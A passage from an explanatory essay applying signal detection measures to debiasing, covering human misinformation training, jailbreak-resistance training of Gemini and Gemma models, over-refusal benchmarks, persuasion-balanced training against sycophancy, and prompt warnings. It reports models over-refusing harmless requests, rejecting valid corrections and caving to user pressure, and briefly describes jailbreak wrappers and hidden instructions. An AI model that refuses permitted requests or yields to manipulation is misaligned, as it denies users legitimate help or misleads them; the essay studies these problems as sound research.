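| Harmony Square | Yes | −0.19 | +0.77 | +0.96 |
| Bad News | No | −0.37 | −0.27 | +0.10 |
| Bad News | Yes | −0.26 | +0.20 | +0.46 |

With feedback, players became better at telling real news from false, even though their trust in false items fell by less than it did without feedback. Most of the improvement came from recognising real news. If only trust in false items had been measured, the feedback would have seemed to make both games worse.

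These results are less secure than those of the first two experiments, because the researchers could not assign players at random and switched the feedback on and off at different times instead. When they repeated the analysis with AUC, the improvement was moderate for Harmony Square (0.39 standard deviations) and much smaller for Bad News (0.06 in the experiment in the table). In another Bad News experiment, which used a validated set of headlines, the improvement was not statistically significant. Nobody received feedback without playing a game first, so the feedback exercise might work just as well alone.

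Leder and colleagues also question whether the extra suspicion matters much. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had warned that it could have devastating consequences if people stopped believing, for example, that vaccines work. Leder and colleagues call this hyperbolic, arguing that someone whose rating of a real headline falls from 6.5 to 6 out of 7 still trusts it. They point to a separate study that found no loss of general trust in the media or institutions, and to British research in which belief in fake news predicted lower vaccine uptake across regions but belief in real news did not predict uptake.

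Seabrooke and colleagues reply, in effect, that most people see far more true news than false. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 headlines a person sees are false. Course A in the invented example would make that person reject 10 more false headlines and 190 more true ones.

The worry about suspicion is more serious for language models. A reader who rates a headline 6 instead of 6.5 still trusts it, but a model that refuses a harmless request gives the user no answer. Because most requests are harmless, even a small rise in the false alarm rate can affect many people.

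### Applying the measures to a language model

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) report enough figures to separate judgement from suspicion in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the model to resist jailbreaks using two forms of consistency training: ACT, which works on the model's internal activity, and BCT, which works on its written answers. They also tried ordinary supervised fine-tuning on answers from an older model, and a form of preference optimisation that favoured the model's answer to the clean prompt over its answer to the wrapped one.

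In the table, refusing a harmful request is a hit and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm. ACT's attack success rate of 38.1% therefore gives a hit rate of 61.9%, and its 88.3% rate of answering harmless requests gives a false alarm rate of 11.7%. The values of *d′* and *c* are calculated from the published figures, which are averages over two sets of harmful prompts and two sets of harmless ones.

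| Training | Attack success rate | Harmless requests answered | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 93.8% | 1.3 | +0.9 |
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% | 1.5 | +0.4 |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% | 2.3 | −0.4 |
| Preference optimisation | 5.8% | 73.8% | 2.2 | −0.5 |
| Fine-tuning on older answers | 12.6% | 85.1% | 2.2 | −0.1 |

BCT discriminates better than ACT and also makes the model refuse more readily. The untrained model answered nearly everything, including more than half of the attacks. ACT made it less permissive but hardly improved its discrimination. The model fine-tuned on older answers let through about twice as many attacks as the BCT model, but its *d′* is almost the same. These two models differ mostly in how readily they refuse, which a developer might be able to adjust without a better training method.

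These values are only approximate, because averaging can hide differences between the test sets. One harmful set, from WildguardTest, and one harmless set, from WildJailbreak, both consist of jailbreak-style prompts. Comparing these two sets is fairest, because a prompt's style doesn't reveal whether it is harmful. On this pair, *d′* was about 2.1 without training and 2.0 after BCT, while *c* fell from +1.0 to −0.4. BCT seems to have made the model more suspicious of these prompts without improving its judgement, much as Bad News did to people.

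With the other pair, harmful prompts from ClearHarm and harmless ones from XSTest, *d′* instead rises from about 0.8 to 2.7. But the harmful prompts had jailbreak wrappers and the harmless ones were mostly plain questions, so a model could score well by refusing anything that looked like a jailbreak.

Neither pair is conclusive. The WildJailbreak set contained only 105 harmless prompts, and the untrained model refused about two of them, so a few more refusals would have lowered its *d′* noticeably. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the replies, and when the researchers checked a selection of harder cases by hand, they agreed with its verdicts on harmless requests only 79% of the time. It judged only whether the model refused, so a vague or useless reply could still count as an answer.

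### Tests of over-refusal

XSTest and OR-Bench both test for over-refusal with harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. To answer correctly, a model has to understand the question rather than react to the word "kill". Irpan and colleagues used OR-Bench and a set of harmful requests to choose the best version from each training method, and kept XSTest for the final results. The separate test matters because the version that scores best during selection is partly the luckiest, which can make its score on the selection test too high.

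The scores also need a matching measure of harmful compliance. Before any extra training, Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, refused 25.6% of the XSTest requests, while its successor, Gemma 3 27B, refused only 7.0%. But the attack success rate also rose, from 71.3% to 76.4% on ClearHarm and from 44.4% to 55.5% on WildguardTest. Averaged over all four sets, *d′* rose from about 0.8 to 1.2, so the newer model discriminated better, but some of the fall in over-refusal came from a greater willingness to answer everything.

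Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 10.5% of the XSTest requests before BCT and 22.1% after it. On the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, its refusals rose from 1.9% to 26.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a 2025 model, and a developer should measure over-refusal again on any newer one. Test designers also chose these requests because they look harmful, so the results are a poor guide to how often the model would refuse an ordinary user.

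### Training a model to accept good corrections

Over-refusal has a counterpart in factual conversations, where a model can start rejecting valid corrections. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) used a method they call persuasion-balanced training to teach models to keep right answers under pressure and give up wrong ones.

The training data come from arguments over trivia questions between two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B (7 and 8 billion parameters). Both models answer alone before the argument starts, because otherwise the second to answer tends to copy the first. They then take turns to persuade and respond. A persuading model writes several versions of its turn, which appeal to logic, emotion or its own credibility. A responding model writes one version inclined to accept the other's answer and one inclined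 to resist it. Each version starts a new branch in a tree of possible conversations, and a branch ends when the models agree or after four turns.

Each reply *y* in the tree then receives a score:

$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y' \in C(y)} s(y')$$

Here correct(*y*) is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 if it doesn't, and *C*(*y*) is the set of replies that directly follow it. Suppose one model has said that the capital of Australia is Canberra and the other insists on Sydney. If the first model sticks to Canberra and two correct replies follow, with nothing after them, its reply scores 3. If it switches to Sydney and the conversation ends there, its reply scores 0. The two replies form a training pair, with the higher-scoring one marked as better. Because the score includes later replies, a turn that says only "I disagree" can score well if it leads to the right answer.

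Some pairs teach the model to resist a bad argument and others to accept a good one. The trees produced more of the first kind, so Stengel-Eskin and colleagues discarded some to balance the data. They first fine-tuned a model on the better replies and then trained it on the pairs with preference optimisation. For comparison, they trained other models on only one kind of pair.

Half of the test conversations began with a right answer and a misleading challenge, and the other half with a wrong answer and a valid correction. The table gives the percentage of each kind in which the model ended with the right answer.

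| Model and training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a right correction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 27.1 | 59.2 | 43.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, accept-only | 27.6 | 57.4 | 42.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, resist-only | 54.7 | 19.4 | 37.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, balanced | 61.7 | 60.2 | 61.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, none | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, accept-only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, resist-only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
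| Llama-3.1-70B, balanced | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

A model that ignored the other speaker and kept or changed its answer at random would have an expected average of at most 50%. The untrained 8B model did worse than that. Resist-only training doubled the rate at which it kept right answers, but cut the rate at which it accepted valid corrections to about a third. If keeping an answer is the positive response, *d′* went from about −0.4 to −0.7 while *c* went from +0.4 to −0.5. The model kept its answers more often but was no better at judging when it should. Balanced training gave a *d′* of about 0.6 and a *c* close to 0. These values are rough, because a model that failed to accept a correction may have switched to another wrong answer instead of keeping its first.

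The 70B model gained almost as much from balanced training as the 8B model (16.6 points on average versus 17.8), although the training conversations came from much smaller models. Mistral-7B gained less. It kept right answers 53.0% of the time, up from 25.3%, but accepted 59.2% of corrections, down from 65.6%.

Testing only for resistance would have favoured the wrong training. When an adversary argued for misinformation, the untrained 70B model adopted it 60.8% of the time, the balanced model 22.7% and the resist-only model 15.1%. In another test, the researchers replied to each answer by doubting it and asking whether the model was sure. The resist-only model's accuracy fell by just 0.4 points, while the untrained model's fell by 33. But the resist-only model had started at 43.9%, compared with 73.1% for the untrained model, partly because some training runs had produced models that refused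 to answer questions. The balanced model scored 73.2% before the challenge and 73.4% after it.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could also predict with about 96% accuracy whether the balanced 8B model would switch answers, based on the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and the proposed one. The quality of the decision therefore depends on the knowledge already in the model. If it assigns a higher probability to a false answer than to the true one, this training offers little protection, and the model may also reject a valid correction.

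All the training questions had short, definite answers, so the results may not extend to advice or disputed topics, though there is some evidence of transfer. The researchers had the 70B and 8B models discuss questions that required several steps of common-sense reasoning. Before training, the pair's average accuracy was 78.5% when the smaller model spoke first and 73.2% when the larger one did. After balanced training of the larger model, accuracy was 77.7% when the smaller model spoke first and 78.5% when the larger one did. The training mostly stopped the weaker model from talking the stronger one out of right answers, and did not raise the pair's highest accuracy.

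### Choosing test sets and training data

For every kind of manipulation in a test, a developer should include legitimate prompts that look similar. For example, harmful role-play should be paired with harmless role-play, baseless challenges to right answers with valid corrections of wrong ones, and web pages containing hidden instructions with forms whose instructions the user wants the model to follow. If the manipulative and legitimate prompts differ in length or style, the model may score well by detecting that difference instead of judging the request.

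The legitimate half also needs enough prompts. With 100 harmless prompts, a measured refusal rate of 25% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and reducing that to 3 points takes about 800 prompts. The developer should report both rates, along with *d′* and *c*, for each matched pair of sets, and do the same for the untrained model.

Improving *d′* is always worthwhile, but the best value of *c* depends on what mistakes cost. If the assumptions behind *d′* hold, the criterion that minimises the total cost is

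$$c = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,C_0}{p_1\,C_1}\right)$$

Here *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the shares of harmless and harmful requests, *C*₀ is how bad it is to refuse a harmless request, and *C*₁ is how bad it is to answer a harmful one. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and *d′* is 2.3. If answering a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, *c* should be about 0. If it is 10,000 times as bad, *c* should be about −1, and if it is only 10 times as bad, about +2. A developer may therefore want a model to refuse readily when a request could help someone make a weapon, and rarely when the worst outcome is a mildly offensive piece of writing. The values of *p*₀ and *p*₁ must describe requests like those in the test, which look suspicious even when harmless, and will differ from the shares in everyday use.

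Training data also need legitimate prompts with helpful answers. Irpan and colleagues left these out to compare the methods in isolation. They note that developers normally include them, and they expect that doing so would fix the over-refusal, but they didn't test this. The best evidence that balance helps comes from the persuasion experiments, where models trained only to resist lost much of their ability to accept corrections. The feedback exercises for people also included real headlines, and most of the improvement appeared on those.

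No experiment here establishes the right proportion of attacks to legitimate examples. Equal numbers are a sensible start, since a model that sees mostly attacks in training may learn that refusing is usually correct, much as people seem to learn to reject headlines when most of the ones they see are false. After each round of training, the developer can check *c* on separate test sets and add more legitimate examples if the model has begun to refuse too readily.

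## Warnings and instructions

The easiest way to protect a person or model from bias or manipulation is to warn them about it. A psychologist can do this with one sentence before an experiment, and a developer can put the same kind of sentence in the system prompt, the text at the start of a conversation that sets out how a model should behave. The model needs no training, and the developer can delete the sentence if it does harm. Warnings are the first two steps on Fischhoff's ladder of debiasing methods, but they often work less well than hoped.

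### Why knowing about a bias is rarely enough

Korteling and colleagues cite Fischhoff and four other sources for the conclusion that teaching people about biases in the abstract is not enough to reduce them. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke offered an explanation in *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* (1994). They argued that people can correct an unwanted influence on their judgement only if they meet four conditions:

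1. They notice the influence.
2. They want to correct it.
3. They know which way it pushed them, and how far.
4. They are able to adjust their answer by that amount.

Suppose a teacher marks an essay just after a colleague has called the pupil lazy. To correct for the comment, the teacher has to realise that it may have affected the mark, and care enough to adjust the mark. The teacher then has to estimate how much the comment lowered the mark, which is difficult without knowing what the mark would otherwise have been. A teacher who overestimates the effect will give the pupil too high a mark.

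Econlib's *overcoming bias* (2010) quotes Wilson and Brekke's survey of studies in which researchers drew people's attention to a possible bias. Sometimes the bias disappeared, sometimes people corrected too little or too much, and sometimes they didn't adjust at all. In one line of research, people who had been led to think about kindness usually judged a stranger to be kinder. When they realised that something arbitrary had prompted the thought, they often judged the stranger to be less kind than they normally would. Priming findings don't always replicate, but anyone who knows the direction of a bias without knowing its size can overcorrect in the same way.

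A warning can also fail because people think it applies to someone else. Psychologists call this the bias blind spot, the tendency to see oneself as less biased than one's peers. Korteling and colleagues note that people usually feel confident in their judgements even when they know about their biases. Someone with a strong blind spot may understand a warning and still see no reason to act on it.

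### Warnings about persuasion

Warning people that someone is about to try to persuade them can make them harder to persuade. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) pooled experiments in which people learned, up to 15 minutes in advance, that they would receive a message opposing their views. Across 17 studies, the message shifted the attitudes of warned people 0.38 standard deviations less than those of people who received it without a warning, and 94% of the studies found a difference in this direction. Warned people may still have been persuaded a little. In seven studies, their attitudes ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to the message than those of people who never received it, although this difference could be due to chance if the true effect varies between studies.

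Warnings had the opposite effect before the message arrived. In 20 studies, people who had received only the warning moved 0.37 standard deviations towards the position they expected to hear. The shift was 0.71 when they expected an expert and about zero when they expected a peer. Wood and Quinn think people agree in advance to avoid feeling gullible when the message later persuades them.

Warnings seem to work better when the topic matters to people and they have time to prepare after the warning. Six of the studies varied how much the topic mattered to participants, and in five of them the warning produced more resistance when the topic mattered more. In three experiments, including two of those six, researchers distracted some participants between the warning and the message. The warnings produced resistance of 0.69 to 1.57 standard deviations in participants who weren't distracted and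 none in those who were.

People warned about a persuasive message often prepare a one-sided case against it. Wood and Quinn describe them as thinking of arguments for their own view and against the coming message, which would make them harder to persuade even if the message were right. The pooled results measure how much people's attitudes changed, not whether they should have changed, so they can't show whether warnings make people better at telling sound messages from misleading ones or just less willing to accept messages in general.

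In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002), Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues taught people to distinguish advertisements that used a relevant expert from those that used a fake authority. In their first experiment, the lesson made the deceptive advertisements less persuasive and the legitimate ones more persuasive. In the second, the effect extended to new advertisements and lasted beyond the session.

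The third experiment addressed people's belief that advertising fools only others. Some participants first judged a deceptive advertisement, and the researchers then told them that if they had found it even somewhat convincing, it had fooled them. This produced the most resistance to deceptive advertisements, much more than simply telling people they were vulnerable. These experiments are the best human evidence for warnings, but the participants also received a rule for telling good appeals from bad ones, so a warning alone might not work as well.

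### Naming the bias in a prompt

Researchers have tried both specific and general warnings on language models. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, borrowed two instructions from crowdsourcing, in which many online workers label data. AwaRe (Awareness Reminder) tells the model to be aware of a named bias. SoPro (Social Projection) tells the model to answer as it believes most people would, which is meant to discourage idiosyncratic answers.

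GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged which of two answers was better, choosing between answers that 16 models gave to 50 questions. To test for the bandwagon effect, the tendency to follow a majority, the researchers stated in the prompt that most people preferred one answer. They then repeated the comparison with the majority preferring the other answer. The table shows how often each model sided with the majority both times.

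| Instruction | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 21.4% |
| Give a reason for the judgement | 36.8% | 16.5% |
| AwaRe | 26.0% | 14.2% |
| SoPro | 95.5% | 25.5% |

SoPro did badly because it told the model to answer like the majority in a prompt that also stated which answer the majority preferred. AwaRe roughly halved the effect of that statement on GPT-3.5. But it hardly changed either model's tendency to choose an answer because of its position, and GPT-3.5's preference for longer answers grew slightly. One possible reason is that the model can identify and disregard a sentence about the majority, but nothing in the text marks the influence of an answer's position.

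The bandwagon score is also a flawed way to test warnings because it can't detect the overcorrection that Wilson and Brekke described. A model that always chose the answer the majority rejected would get a perfect score of 0%, even though the majority would still be determining its answers. The score doesn't measure whether the model chose the better answer, either. A model that chose at random would score 25%, close to GPT-3.5's result with AwaRe.

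AwaRe has a practical limit too, which Sumita and colleagues acknowledge. Someone has to know in advance which bias to name.

### General warnings and rewritten prompts

A general warning would avoid this problem. Echterhoff and colleagues tested one in BiasBuster, their set of tests and remedies for human-like biases in models. They told the model to be mindful of cognitive bias, without naming a specific bias. They compared this warning with worked examples of right or wrong behaviour and with a method they call selfhelp, in which the model rewrites the prompt to remove anything that might bias a reader, then answers the new version.

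In the framing test, the model played an admissions officer and read a student's profile. One version of the prompt asked whether to admit the student, and the other asked whether to reject them. Both versions should lead to the same admission rate.

| Method | GPT-3.5, "admit?" | GPT-3.5, "reject?" | GPT-4, "admit?" | GPT-4, "reject?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 52.0% | 37.5% | 78.0% |
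| General warning | 55.5% | 52.0% | 36.0% | 83.0% |
| One example | 44.5% | 35.0% | 42.5% | 83.5% |
| A right and a wrong example | 41.0% | 38.0% | 37.0% | 94.0% |
| Rewritten prompt | 43.5% | 51.5% | 27.0% | 28.0% |

The general warning nearly closed the gap in GPT-3.5 but slightly widened it in GPT-4. Rewriting the prompt cut the gap in GPT-4 from 40.5 points to 1 and brought the admission rate close to the 30% that the prompt had described as typical.

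In another test, GPT-3.5 classified students as good at maths or not, using profiles that were identical except for whether the student was described as male or female. It classified 65.0% of the women and 56.5% of the men as good at maths. With the general warning, these figures rose to 92.5% and 77.0%, so the gap grew from 8.5 to 15.5 percentage points. With an example of the bias, they fell to 0.5% and 0%. Judged by the gap alone, the example would count as a success, although the model now classified almost nobody as good at maths.

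Of the methods here, these examples come closest to showing people that an advertisement has fooled them. The comparison is loose because the researchers wrote the examples, whereas Sagarin's participants saw a mistake they had just made. Still, the results suggest that a model may copy the answer in an example without learning what the example was meant to teach.

Rewriting also has limits. GPT-4 removed the gender information from every prompt, but GPT-3.5 left it in most of them. Rewriting also can't help when the bias comes from the model's own earlier decisions. There, Echterhoff and colleagues had the models review those decisions and change any that might be biased. GPT-4 changed 17.5% of them, while the two Llama 2 models changed 40% and 52%, which suggests the Llama models were mostly being inconsistent.

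Rewriting worked better than a warning in GPT-4 because it removed the misleading words before the model answered. In Soll and colleagues' terms, it is more a change to the task than a correction by the judge. Rewriting would be riskier with manipulative prompts, because the model would have to decide which parts of a user's message are manipulative. If it deleted a valid objection along with the pressure, it would leave its own mistake uncorrected. BiasBuster's prompts contained no such objections and were not designed to stay misleading after rewriting.

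### Warnings that make a model see bias everywhere

A warning relies on the model recognising what it warns about. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, tested this for social stereotypes using BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions. In half of the questions, the text leaves the answer open. For example, it might mention a grandfather and a grandson and ask which was bad with computers. The right answer is "unknown", and choosing the grandfather relies on a stereotype. In the other half, the text states the answer, so the model should give it even if it fits a stereotype.

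The researchers first showed models a text, a question and an answer, and asked whether the answer was biased. Llama2-7B-Chat was good at spotting the biased answers, but it also labelled more than 90% of the unbiased ones as biased, so labelling every answer as biased would work about as well.

They then tried three kinds of debiasing prompt. One asked the model to reconsider its first answer, one added a short phrase about bias, and one asked it to reason step by step to avoid bias. The table shows how often each model answered "unknown". The values of *d′* and *c* are calculated from these figures, with "unknown" counted as a hit when the text did not determine the answer and as a false alarm when it did. These values are approximate because each question had three possible answers.

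| Model and prompt | "Unknown" when right | "Unknown" when wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, none | 78.6% | 7.1% | 2.3 | +0.3 |
| GPT-3.5, reconsider | 87.4% | 30.9% | 1.6 | −0.3 |
| GPT-3.5, added phrase | 93.2% | 44.5% | 1.6 | −0.7 |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 98.0% | 26.8% | 2.7 | −0.7 |
| Mistral-7B, none | 35.9% | 13.4% | 0.7 | +0.7 |
| Mistral-7B, reconsider | 42.0% | 18.0% | 0.7 | +0.6 |
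| Mistral-7B, added phrase | 90.0% | 77.1% | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Mistral-7B, step by step | 85.3% | 54.3% | 0.9 | −0.6 |

All three prompts made GPT-3.5 more likely to answer "unknown", but two of them made it worse at recognizing when that answer was correct. The added phrase had an even larger effect on Mistral-7B, raising its accuracy on open questions from 36% to 90% but lowering its accuracy on settled ones from 77% to 17%. Only the step-by-step prompt made both models better at telling open questions from settled ones, and it also made them much more likely to answer "unknown".

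Evasiveness explained only part of the lost accuracy. When the researchers removed the "unknown" option from the settled questions, the added phrase still cut Mistral-7B's accuracy from 88% to 66%, mostly because the model chose the wrong person more often.

The usual score for this test hides these costs. In settled cases, it is

$$s = 2\left(\frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{not unknown}}}\right) - 1$$

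where the fraction is the share of biased answers among all answers other than "unknown". A score of 0 means no bias in either direction. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-3.5's score on the settled questions improved from 1.87% to 1.49%, while its accuracy fell from 89% to 71%. Each "unknown" simply dropped out of the calculation. Yang and colleagues call such results "false prosperity".

The models in these experiments date from 2022 and 2023, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current ones. Tests published in 2026 report modest gains from simple instructions, but they also use older, open models. *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a debiasing instruction reduced Llama-3.1-8B's stereotyping score from 0.165 to 0.132. A second prompt asking the model to reconsider its answer reduced it to 0.097. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*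 (2026), only one of the prompting methods tried on Llama-3.2 reduced stereotyping in every area tested, and the reduction was marginal. A more capable model may make better use of a warning, but the change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in the framing test shows that developers can't count on it.

### Wilson and Brekke's conditions in a model

Wilson and Brekke's conditions help explain these mixed results. In the earlier example, where a user suggests Sydney as the capital of Australia, the system prompt could warn that users may press the model to agree with them.

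The model first has to recognise the user's remark as the kind of pressure the warning describes. That is easy here because the remark closely matches the warning, but harder if the pressure comes as a role-play or a quotation from an invented expert. A broader warning covers more cases, but the model may then treat ordinary remarks as pressure, as Llama2-7B-Chat did with unbiased answers. Long conversations may also weaken the warning, much as distraction did in people, though the experiments described here didn't test this in models.

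A model has no self-image to defend, so the bias blind spot is probably not what stops it from trying to correct its answer. Whether it tries depends on how its training taught it to handle conflicting demands. If that training favoured agreeable answers, a one-sentence warning in the system prompt has to overcome a strong tendency to agree. The user's message may also tell the model to ignore the warning, and a model that gives more weight to the user than to the developer will not try to correct its answer.

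The hardest condition to meet is knowing the direction and size of the influence. A warning about the user's opinion implies the direction, since the opinion pulls the model towards agreement, but it doesn't indicate how strong the pull is. The right amount of correction depends on whether the user has given a good reason. A general warning doesn't indicate even the direction, which may be why it helped GPT-3.5 and not GPT-4 in the framing test. A model that can't estimate the size of the influence can still follow a warning by disagreeing more often or declining to answer.

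Finally, the model has to be able to produce the corrected answer. To name the capital of Australia, it needs only knowledge it already has. For a difficult calculation, it may have to start again without relying on the user's figure, which it can't do if it answers immediately. This may be why asking for reasons helped with the bandwagon effect. But the misleading text stays in the model's context while it reasons, unless the developer removes it or also asks the question without it.

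People often doubt that a warning applies to them, whereas the models tested here usually reacted to the warning but applied it to the wrong cases or overcorrected.

### Deciding whether to add a warning

A warning is worth trying when the developer knows what kind of manipulation to expect, can describe how it differs from legitimate input, and has a model that answers well without the manipulation. Sycophancy on factual questions meets all three conditions. A warning is a poor choice when the manipulation is hard to describe or when the model already refuses too much.

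The wording should cover what to accept as well as what to resist. For sycophancy, it could instruct the model to change its answer when the user gives a reason or new information, and to keep it when the user only expresses confidence or displeasure. Sagarin and colleagues' lesson had this form, and it made legitimate appeals more persuasive. None of the prompts tested on models above included such a rule, so a developer would still have to test this promising idea.

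The test should compare the model with and without the warning on four versions of each question: the question alone, with a wrong hint, with a right hint, and with a valid correction after a wrong answer. The right hint detects overcorrection. If a warning raises accuracy from 60% to 80% when the user suggests a wrong answer, but lowers it from 97% to 75% when the user suggests the right one, the model has started to disagree with users whether or not they are right. The question alone shows whether the warning does harm when there is nothing to resist.

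The developer should also try a warning of the same length about an irrelevant bias. If a warning about the order of options protects the model from social pressure as well as a warning about social pressure does, the model has probably become more cautious in general. The developer should test several wordings of each warning, since one may do well by luck. The tests should include some kinds of manipulation that the warning doesn't name, and some manipulation by attackers who know what the warning says.

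The best warning then becomes the baseline for methods that take more resources. A developer who trains a model to resist pressure should compare it with the original model plus the warning, because comparing it with the original model alone makes the training look more useful than it is.

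## Teaching a reasoning procedure

A reasoning procedure gives people steps to follow, whereas a warning only tells them that something may mislead them. The procedure might be a single question to ask before answering or a rule that takes a semester to learn. It doesn't have to mention any particular trick, so a person or model that learns it could in principle use it against manipulation that never appeared in training. This works to some extent in people. When it fails, it's usually because they don't notice that a problem calls for the procedure.

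### Considering the opposite

The simplest procedure is to ask how things would look if one's current view were wrong. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested it on two tasks, evaluating new evidence about a social issue and checking a first impression of someone's personality. In both, it reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. For the first task, people had to ask themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. People who already feel fair have no reason to change anything when told to be fair, but they can still use this question to check their judgment.

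The procedure also works on anchoring, which earlier researchers had failed to reduce even by telling people about the bias and its direction. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000), an experimenter took a dented ten-year-old Opel to 60 German mechanics and car dealers, suggested that it was worth either 2,800 or 5,000 marks, and asked for their own estimates. Without further prompting, half of the experts gave estimates averaging 2,520 marks after the low suggestion and 3,563 after the high one, a gap of 1,043. Before the other half gave their estimates, the experimenter mentioned a friend who disagreed with the suggested value and asked for arguments against that value. The gap in this group was 347 marks.

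Mussweiler and colleagues think that people who consider whether a car is worth 5,000 marks mostly recall facts that fit that price and base their estimate on them. Arguing against the price brings other facts to mind. The procedure also raised estimates after the low suggestion, when a higher figure was unlikely to offend anyone. This counts against another possible explanation, that a mechanic may be too polite to contradict a customer until the customer invites it.

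The experts' estimates came to depend less on the suggestion, but they didn't all become more accurate. An independent expert had valued the car at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 if bought from one. Arguing against the low suggestion raised the average from 2,520 to 2,783, closer to that range, but arguing against the high one lowered it from 3,563 to 3,130, below the range.

A second experiment suggests why. Mussweiler and colleagues asked 31 students to estimate the chance of two political events, such as Chancellor Kohl's re-election, after comparing it with 20% or 80%. Some first listed three reasons why the event would happen, and others three reasons why it would not. The estimates moved in the direction of the reasons, whichever number the students had seen, but listing reasons did not reliably change the number's effect. The groups were small, but it seems that reasons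 shift a judgement in the direction they support, and so correct a bias only when they oppose it. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that someone who argues against an influence that isn't there may make an accurate judgement less accurate.

*50 Years of Anchoring*, an early version of the large meta-analysis of anchoring, found that anchoring effects were weaker or absent in experiments that included a debiasing intervention. That result covers interventions of every kind, so it is only weak evidence about teaching a reasoning procedure.

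### Why more reasons can make things worse

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning it. The usual advice is to think of ways events could have gone differently. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found that this can increase the bias if people try too hard. In their second experiment, 79 students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who didn't know who had won gave the side they were asked about a 48% chance on average. Those who knew that this side had won said they would have given it 58%. A third group, who also knew the result but first had to list ten ways the losing side could have won, said 68%.

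These students produced almost nine ideas each for the opposite view, but they found the task hard. Sanna and colleagues think the students took the difficulty as a sign that the other side had few ways to win. Students who listed only two ideas found it easier and gave an average of 54%, which did not differ reliably from the average for students who knew the result and listed nothing. *Debiasing the hindsight bias* supports this explanation. People who had to list 12 ways that a football game or an election could have turned out differently showed more hindsight bias, unless they blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge.

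A language model can write ten reasons for almost anything, and it may not treat difficulty as evidence at all. That would protect it from this kind of backfire, but it could also lead the model to give bad arguments too much weight. For example, someone who struggles to argue that Canberra isn't the capital of Australia can take the difficulty as a sign that it is, and a model that easily writes four bad arguments might miss that sign.

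Results from professional work are mixed. Featherston, Shlonsky and colleagues (2019), in *Interventions to Mitigate Bias in Social Work Decision-Making*, found only four relevant studies. One found that a consider-the-opposite approach had no effect on decisions, while others reported success with an online course and with a nomogram, a chart for calculating probabilities.

A later trial was more encouraging. WWCSC (2020), a research centre for children's social care, tested three very brief online exercises on student and qualified social workers in England. In one, participants read about confirmation bias and considered how someone else might interpret the same referral. Cardiff University's *New research shows the potential for improving social work decision-making*, which appears to describe the same trial, reports that people who did this exercise forecast case outcomes more accurately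 afterwards, moving from the equivalent of 25th best out of 100 to 10th. The other two exercises had no effect. Participants judged only two cases after the exercise, so the result doesn't show that the benefit lasts.

### Learning a statistical rule

The best evidence that people can learn a general reasoning procedure comes from teaching them statistics. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught people the law of large numbers, which says that a larger random sample tends to give a better estimate. In one test problem, an old man who has played two slot machines for years says which one pays better. A traveller plays each machine for a couple of minutes and decides that the old man is wrong. A good answer is that the old man has seen far more results.

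The first experiment had 347 participants in five groups. One group read a four-page explanation and watched the experimenter draw samples of coloured gumballs from an urn. A second studied three worked examples, and a third did both. A fourth received a one-sentence definition of the rule, and the fifth received nothing. Everyone then wrote answers to the same problems. Raters marked whether each answer used statistical reasoning and, if so, whether the reasoning was good.

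| Training | Answers that used statistics | Share of those that were good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% |
| One-sentence definition | 44% | 58% |
| Explanation and urn | 56% | 67% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 66% |
| Both | 64% | 71% |

People with full training gave a good statistical answer about 46% of the time, compared with 23% for people with none (both figures come from multiplying the two columns). Mentioning the rule in one sentence made almost no difference.

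The problems involved obvious chance, such as slot machines, things that one can measure, such as sports results, or personal judgements, such as which college a student would like better. People used statistics in 75% of their answers about chance, 48% about measurable things and 33% about personal judgements, but when they used statistics, they did so about equally well on all three. Training also helped about equally with all three, although the worked examples dealt only with measurable things. In a second experiment with 166 students, Fong and colleagues varied the subject of the examples, and the students again improved as much on other subjects as on the one they had studied.

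Fong and colleagues also checked whether training led people to misapply the rule, for instance by calling a sample too small when it was large but biased. Training made little or no difference on four of the seven problems that could reveal this error. On the other three, the error rate was about 16% with training and 10% without.

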